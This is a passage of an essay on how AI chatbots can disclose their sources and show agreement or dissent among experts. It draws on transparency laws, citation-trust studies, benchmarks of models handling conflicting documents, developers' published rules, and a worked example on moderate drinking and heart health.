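Two recent laws require developers to describe their training data. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training", and Huang and colleagues cite this requirement as a motive for their work. The European Commission's template for the summary, issued in July 2025, requires providers to name the main public datasets they used, describe their other sources (such as licensed, user and synthetic data), and list the most heavily used web domains. Large companies must list the top 10 percent of domains by the amount of text collected.

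California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets on their websites. The summary must cover, among other things, the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, when the data were collected, and whether they include copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data.

A newspaper can learn from these summaries whether a company probably used its website, and a researcher can learn whether medical journals were among the sources. But the summaries don't show where a particular answer came from. A model's summary is the same whatever the user asks, and a list of domains doesn't show which pages influenced a given sentence. The summaries also omit the pages that a search finds when a user asks a question. Publishing all the training data isn't enough by itself either. The Allen Institute did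 this for Olmo, but users still needed OLMoTrace to connect an answer with particular documents, and OLMoTrace only matches wording.

A law could more easily require developers to provide search logs and label answers recalled from training than to trace those answers to their sources. Developers already know which pages their systems retrieve, but no current method reliably identifies the training documents behind a sentence.

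### Whether readers open the links

Citations protect a reader only if somebody checks them. The Pew Research Center examined the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on about 1 percent of visits to results pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8 percent of those visits, and on 15 percent of visits to pages without a summary. Most citations in such summaries therefore probably go unread, although many of these searches were probably trivial, and people who ask a chatbot about their health may be more careful.

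Readers may trust an answer more because it has citations, whatever the citations contain. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Yifan Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people read a chatbot's answers with no citations, one or five. They reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the researchers had chosen the citations at random. Those who checked the citations reported less trust. Participants chose whether to check, so this may be partly because people who already doubted an answer were more likely to do so.

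Professionals may behave differently. In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, doctors in the United States and the Netherlands said they checked a model's references and judged how reliable the sources were. One used Perplexity because it showed its references. Doctors also said that checking gave them a sense of security, which is reasonable if they read the sources closely but risky if they only recognise a familiar name. Patients often lack the time, training or journal subscriptions to check references or judge their reliability.

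An interface can make checking easier by showing the relevant sentence from the page beside the claim, with the page's publisher and date. A voter could then quickly compare the deadline in the answer with the one on the page. The software should copy the sentence directly from the page, since the model could misquote it.

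## Showing agreement and dissent among the sources

A chatbot can put the exact supporting sentence beside every claim and still leave the reader unaware that other experts reject the claim. Committees, too, have long had to decide how much disagreement to show. In 1956, when nuclear weapons tests were spreading fallout, a US National Academy of Sciences panel of geneticists disagreed about how much harm a given dose of radiation would do to later generations, and some members doubted that anyone could estimate it. They nevertheless signed a single report recommending that people receive on average no more than 10 roentgens (a unit of radiation exposure) from man-made sources by the age of 30. *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (Beatty 2006) examines how the panel weighed the advantages of consensus against those of accurately reporting what its members disagreed about, and how much.

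The defence of their decision is that a visibly divided panel might have left the question to a less reliable body, most obviously the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests and was playing down the danger. The geneticists did agree that radiation causes harmful mutations and that people should receive as little of it as possible, so a joint recommendation expressed a view they shared.

The objection is that readers could not weigh a dissent they didn't know about. A senator deciding whether to support a test ban had reason to ask whether most of the panel had arrived at 10 roentgens themselves or had merely accepted it. The consensus also proved fragile. Politicians used the report for a range of purposes, and some of the scientists became disaffected.

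The report is still the panel's testimony on Tollefsen's account, because the panel settled on a position and expressed it, but it misleads on the summative account, because it expresses more agreement than the members had. Calabrese and Giordano (2022), in *Ethical Issues in the US 1956 National Academy of Sciences BEAR I*, add that letters by four panellists indicate that a third party wrote the public version. If so, readers were even further from the members' own views than they knew. However, Calabrese is a persistent critic of the panel, and on Lackey's account a group can speak through words that someone else drafted.

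A chatbot's maker has a weaker excuse for a united answer than the geneticists, who deliberated and had a reason for speaking with one voice. When a chatbot gives a single answer about wine, usually nobody has decided that the public is better off without the dissent, and low-temperature sampling may have dropped the minority view. Part of the geneticists' defence still applies, because a user who is told only that "experts disagree" may turn to an influencer who sounds certain.

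### How many agree, who they are and what the dissenters think

An answer can report how many sources agree, how independent and expert they are, and what reasons the dissenters give. The number that agree is of little use by itself. If nine out of ten web pages state that wine protects the heart, eight of those nine may have copied one press release, and the page that disagrees may be the only one written by a cardiologist.

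The dissenters' reasons help a reader judge whether the dispute concerns her. "Some experts disagree" could refer to a researcher who thinks the standard studies of alcohol compared drinkers with the wrong people, which would call the evidence into question for everyone. It could also refer to a doctor who accepts those studies but advises against drinking only for patients with an irregular heartbeat.

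*Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) describes a system that checks a claim separately against PubMed (a database of medical research), Google results and Wikipedia, then reports where they agree and how confident the model is in each verdict. Confidence was generally highest when all three agreed. A reader could learn from such a report that the Google results support a claim and Wikipedia doesn't. But all three are places to search and may lead back to the same paper, so their agreement isn't necessarily independent confirmation.

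### False unanimity and false balance

An answer shows false unanimity if it presents a disputed claim as settled. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) asked the search chatbot Perplexity in September 2025, "Should we all get vaccinated?" Perplexity found several reliable documents with differing views but replied, "Yes, it is strongly recommended that everyone gets vaccinated," without mentioning people with severe allergies or other medical reasons not to be vaccinated. The same question could also lead to false balance, which means presenting a settled claim as disputed or giving a fringe view the same standing as a well-supported one. An answer would do this if it gave equal space to the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism.

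Two ratios from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) help to separate the faults. If *H* is the set of views that people support or regard as defensible, and *M* is the set of views in the model's answer, then

coverage = |*M* ∩ *H*| / |*H*| and validity = |*M* ∩ *H*| / |*M*|.

Suppose there are four defensible views about moderate drinking, and a chatbot presents two of them along with the claim that red wine cures heart disease. Its coverage is 50 percent, because it presents two of the four defensible views, and its validity is 67 percent, because two of the three views it presents are defensible. Low coverage suggests false unanimity, and low validity suggests false balance.

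The ratios don't measure how much weight the answer gives each view. A chatbot could score 100 percent on both by presenting all four views and nothing else, even if it gave a view held by one cardiologist in fifty as much space as a view held by forty.

Adding a count may not fix this. In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler told participants how many experts on a panel took each side of various questions. Participants who also read a comment from one expert on each side perceived less agreement among the experts than participants who saw the same counts without comments. They also distinguished less clearly between questions that divided the panel and questions on which it largely agreed. A chatbot that reports a lopsided majority and then quotes one expert from each side could therefore mislead people without stating anything false.

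### How models answer when documents conflict

Answers based on retrieved documents are the easiest to test for these faults, because researchers know which documents the model had. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 458 questions, most with about ten Google results. Two trained annotators labelled how the results for each question related to one another, and a third reviewed the labels. The team defined how a model should answer for each type of relation. For example, it should give the latest figure when pages differ because some are out of date, and describe the debate neutrally when they report conflicting opinions or research findings.

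The table shows how often the best model in the study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, gave the right kind of answer. The researchers tested it with ordinary instructions, then had it name the type of conflict before answering, and finally told it the correct type.

| Relation between the documents | Right kind of answer | Ordinary instructions | Model names the type first | Model is told the type |
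|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | A direct answer | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Different but compatible information | A combined answer | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated or false information | The current, correct answer | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | A neutral account of the debate | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

With ordinary instructions, the model handled real disagreement badly. Cattan and colleagues read a sample of the failures and found answers that gave only one side or leaned heavily towards it. Having the model name the type of conflict first doubled its success where the documents disagreed, but slightly reduced it where they agreed. Failures where they agreed often involved hedging about something that wasn't in doubt, so the instruction may make false unanimity less common but false balance slightly more common.

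Gemini 2.5 Flash also marked the answers, including its own. Its marks matched human judgements 89 percent of the time on a sample of 100, so small differences in the table mean little. The gap between 36 and 73 percent is too large to dismiss.

The main difficulty seems to be recognising what kind of disagreement the documents contain. The best model in the 2025 study named the type correctly 65 percent of the time. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri and Kapoor (2026) gave the same task to 11 cheaper "decision models", which scored between 50 and 67 percent. They also found that the documents' dates had no measurable effect on the results. This is surprising because a date is the obvious way to tell an outdated page from a dissenting one.

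*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) used a different kind of test, in which invented text summaries and figures contradicted each other. Models followed the more recent evidence more consistently than they followed explicit information about which source was reliable. Favoring recent evidence is useful for facts that change, such as the number of countries or planets, but it would be a poor way to choose between two expert reviews published a month apart.

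Models can also miss a contradiction altogether. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which a text of about 1,000 words contained two incompatible answers to a question. Almost every time, the models gave one answer and didn't mention the other. The prompt asked for only a name, which discourages caveats, but the models still didn't mention most of the contradictions when the researchers removed that instruction.

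Asking a model for balance can make little difference. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues had three models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, write short reports on 100 controversial topics from documents that disagreed. They split each report into single claims and counted those that at least one document supported and another contradicted. With no instruction about balance, 51 percent of GPT-5.4 Mini's claims were disputed in this way. Detailed instructions to hedge, attribute claims and point out conflicts lowered the share to 50 percent. The same instructions raised the share for Qwen3, another of the three models, from 54 to 56 percent.

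The measure may partly explain these results. If a report states that one review found a benefit and another found harm, the scoring can split this into two claims, each contradicted by at least one document. A fair account of a dispute would then score badly. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call the results suggestive.

They had more success with specific feedback. In a separate test using multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, they told a model which of its claims the retrieved documents contradicted and had it answer again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 74 percent of its wrong answers on questions with such conflicts, and changed only 3 percent of its right ones to wrong ones. In one failure, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several official-looking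 pages said chewing was illegal too. Pointing out a conflict doesn't show the model which side is right, and it may then adopt the majority view.

### Whether answers cover the range of views

Questions of value, such as whether the death penalty is just, may have no correct answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) proposed that a model could respond to such questions with the whole range of reasonable answers, an approach it called Overton pluralism. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of positions that public debate treats as acceptable.

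In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how close models come to this. They recruited 1,208 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, sex, ethnicity and party, and gave each three questions from a set of 60. Participants wrote their own answers, voted on one another's, and rated how well answers from eight models represented their view. The researchers used the votes to group participants with similar opinions. They counted a model as covering a group's view if the group rated its answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

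On average, the models covered 35 to 41 percent of the views on a question. On gun control, participants' votes divided them into six groups. OpenAI's o4-mini satisfied two of them, people who wanted stricter laws (about 61 percent of participants) and people with a mixed position (about 5 percent), so its coverage was 33 percent. The other seven models satisfied none of the six. If a view counted as covered when at least one of the eight models covered it, coverage across all 60 questions would still be only 69 percent.

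The standard behind these figures is very high. One question, about firing government workers, divided participants into 19 groups, and no answer of readable length could satisfy them all. A person may also rate an accurate description of her view poorly because it lacks warmth. The result that accounts for group size is more telling. Answers that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have covered 52 percent of participants, and only one model, DeepSeek V3, did better.

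The eight models date from 2024 and 2025. Poole-Dayan and colleagues later used a language model to predict how people would rate three newer models on the 15 political questions, and the newer models were not consistently better. Grok 4 and GPT-5.1 scored 35 and 33 percent, close to o4-mini's 36, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 19 percent, the lowest of all.

Users may also see a narrower range of views if they reveal their own opinion. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with what people had written in real discussions, and found that coverage systematically fell when the model was given the user's beliefs. Someone who mentions that she enjoys a nightly glass of wine may therefore hear less from doctors who advise against it, although their advice is more useful to her than to someone who doesn't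 drink.

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* is more favourable to post-training. It found that the apparent loss of variety between a trained model's answers occurs largely because training removes poor responses and produces longer answers that combine what several of the base model's answers would have contained. A user who asks once could then see more views than before, even if she would get much the same answer by asking again.

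Applying Overton pluralism to factual questions is risky. Under the definition Poole-Dayan and colleagues report, an answer is reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The second condition would admit a popular medical misconception. For a question about the heart, the relevant range of views is that found among people who have studied the evidence.

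### The developers' rules

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's published Model Spec as its formal framework for model behaviour. The February 2025 revision encouraged the model to answer politically or culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully, without promoting an agenda. Under the relevant rule, "Assume an objective point of view", the model should describe significant views fairly, especially those with good evidence, and avoid a false neutrality that gives too much weight to views without factual support.

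Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists this as a user-level rule, meaning a default that users can override, for example by asking for a one-sided essay. OpenAI also cites the Spec's statement that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* objects that it is naive or disingenuous to imply that the "important context" for an answer can be separated from controversy. The objection has some force, because people who disagree about a topic usually also disagree about which facts are important context.

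Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives similar guidance. Claude should by default offer balanced information on contested political questions and generally keep its own opinions to itself. This reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should state the facts plainly, even if some people won't like them. It should also match its confidence to the evidence, even if that means disagreeing with an official scientific or government body.

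Both companies thus warn against false balance. Their rules are harder to apply when official bodies contradict each other, as they do about alcohol. The model then has to assess how strong the evidence is and how many experts accept it, but the experiments on conflicting documents show that models often fail to detect the dispute.

### Graded confidence and dissenting opinions

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has standard terms for showing how far its sources agree. It grades the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. It uses both grades to set a level of confidence, from very low to very high. When it can estimate a probability, it uses a second set of terms, in which "likely" means at least 66 percent and "very likely" at least 90 percent.

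Grading evidence and agreement separately is useful because one can be strong while the other is weak. A hundred scientists may agree about something that only two small studies have tested. Many studies have examined the claim that moderate drinkers die less often of heart disease, but there is little agreement about what they mean.

In 2014 David Budescu and colleagues reported that people in 24 countries took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intends, so "very likely" sounded less certain to them than it should have. Printing the numerical range beside the words reduced the error. A chatbot that used these terms would need to print the ranges too. It would also need a basis for choosing each term, because IPCC authors spend years reviewing the research and defend their grades to other experts, while a model can write "high confidence" without any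 such review.

The US Supreme Court settles questions and still publishes its disagreements. It announces how each justice voted, and dissenters can explain their reasons, but the majority's ruling is binding. This example weakens the defence of the 1956 panel, which could perhaps have recommended 10 roentgens and printed the objections in an appendix.

Judges have sometimes shared the panel's worry, however. Two years before the geneticists reported, Chief Justice Earl Warren worked to make the ruling against school segregation unanimous, partly because he expected resistance to it. A 2009 experiment by Zink, Spriggs and Scott gives his concern some support. People were more willing to accept a unanimous decision, even when they were inclined to disagree with it. Michael Salamone found in 2014 that the effect depends on the issue. Both studies show that unanimity persuades people, which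 makes false unanimity in a chatbot's answer more harmful. They don't show that dissents confuse readers, because they measured whether people accept a ruling, not whether they understand the vote.

### A disclosure for the alcohol question

Two reviews disagree about whether moderate drinking is good for the heart, a question someone might ask a chatbot. The US government commissioned both to help it write dietary guidelines. Congress directed the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to examine the evidence, while a health department committee that coordinates work against underage drinking had supported a separate panel of scientists since 2022.

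In a December 2024 review, the National Academies concluded with moderate certainty that moderate drinkers had a lower risk of death from cardiovascular disease and from all causes than people who didn't drink. The Washington Times (2024) put the reduction in deaths from all causes at 16 percent. The other panel's January 2025 draft indicated that even low amounts of alcohol raise the risk of death, according to Healio's *How safe is it to drink alcohol?* (2025).

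Part of the difference comes from the methods. The National Academies' *Review of Evidence on Alcohol and Health* (2025) covered studies published between January 2019 and September 2023, and mainly compared the death rates of moderate drinkers with those of people who had never drunk. The second panel estimated how many deaths alcohol causes through particular diseases and injuries. VinePair, a drinks magazine, notes that this panel drew on reviews of observational studies and used no randomised trials. The National Academies' findings on deaths are also observational, because nobody has run a long trial that assigned people to drink or abstain and counted the deaths. Moderate drinkers may live longer because they tend to be richer or healthier to begin with.

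The health department's disease prevention office called the reviews "distinct but complementary". Cattan and colleagues count documents as complementary if one person could accept all of them. A reader could just about accept all the reviews by treating them as answers to different questions. But she wants to know whether to have a glass of wine, and the reviews support opposite answers to that question, so a chatbot should present them as conflicting.

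Each review also has critics who question its independence. In *Comments re ICCPUD alcohol health study methodology* (2024), the Consumer Federation of America complained that the National Academies' study lacked transparency, relevant expertise and adequate controls on conflicts of interest. In *New U.S. Alcohol Report Tainted by Bias, Conflicts*, WSWA, a trade association of wine and spirits wholesalers, accused members of the other panel of ties to temperance organisations. The wholesalers have a financial interest in the outcome, but that doesn't make their accusation false.

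Nestle (2025) reported on the blog *Food Politics* that the government invited public comments on both reviews from 15 January 2025. In September 2025, *The New York Times* cited the second panel's scientists in reporting that the health department had withdrawn their report. The new dietary guidelines, published in January 2026, advise Americans to drink less for better health and no longer give a daily limit.

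A chatbot that had searched for this material could answer as follows:

> Expert reviews disagree about whether moderate drinking helps the heart. In December 2024, a US National Academies committee found with moderate certainty that moderate drinkers were less likely to die of heart disease, or of any cause, than people who never drank. In January 2025, a draft review for the US health department found that even low amounts of alcohol raise the overall risk of death. Both rely mainly on studies that observed people's existing habits, so the apparent benefit may come from other differences between drinkers and non-drinkers. Both link alcohol to a higher risk of breast cancer, and neither recommends that anyone start drinking for their health. US guidelines from January 2026 advise drinking less and give no daily limit. This answer is based on a search for major reviews and does not measure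 how many cardiologists hold each view.

The first sentence describes the dispute, so a reader who stops there won't think the question is settled. The shorter answer from earlier sections, that moderate drinking probably doesn't protect the heart, may well be true, but it leaves out the National Academies' finding. "Experts disagree" would be accurate but would give the reader nothing to act on. The longer answer also includes what the reviews have in common, which may be enough for her decision, especially if breast cancer runs in her family.

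The disclosure doesn't measure agreement by the number of web pages. A search on this topic could return the articles in *The Washington Times*, Healio and VinePair along with the wholesalers' statement, and a chatbot might count them as four sources. Their tone varies a good deal, but most of their evidence comes from the same two reviews. The reviews are only partly independent, since both draw on the same broad body of observational research.

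I have left out the accusations of bias from the short answer.

### What disclosure costs

The model answer runs to about 140 words, while a verdict alone would take a dozen. Few people would want this much detail for every question, and most questions don't need it. A user who asks when the *Titanic* set sail should just get the date. A longer answer is easier to justify if qualified experts dissent and knowing this might change what the reader does. Details such as who paid for each review can go behind a link.

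Checking for dissent also takes computing time. The method in *ConflictScore* compares every claim in an answer with every document, and took nearly ten seconds per item in one run. That wait is acceptable for a medical report but long for a chat.

Many users will skip whatever the chatbot puts in a note or behind a link, as they already skip most citations. An important dissent therefore belongs in the first sentence or two of the answer. Some users will still take "reviews disagree" as permission to believe whichever review suits them. Explaining why the reviews disagree makes this harder but can't prevent it.

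Stating agreement as a percentage, such as "78 percent of sources agree", is a mistake because it sounds like a measurement but depends on which pages the search returned and on a model's judgement of what each one supports. Even careful judgements of this kind are uncertain. In *ConflictScore*, the automatic labels were right about 93 percent of the time, and researchers who inspected 50 of the apparent errors traced 28 to mistakes or outdated answers in the human labels. A percentage is even less reliable when a model answers from memory, because the model can't count the texts it was trained on and any figure it gave would be a guess.

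If someone has surveyed cardiologists, a chatbot can report the result with the date and the number who replied. If there is no survey, it should name the organizations that disagree and not give a percentage.
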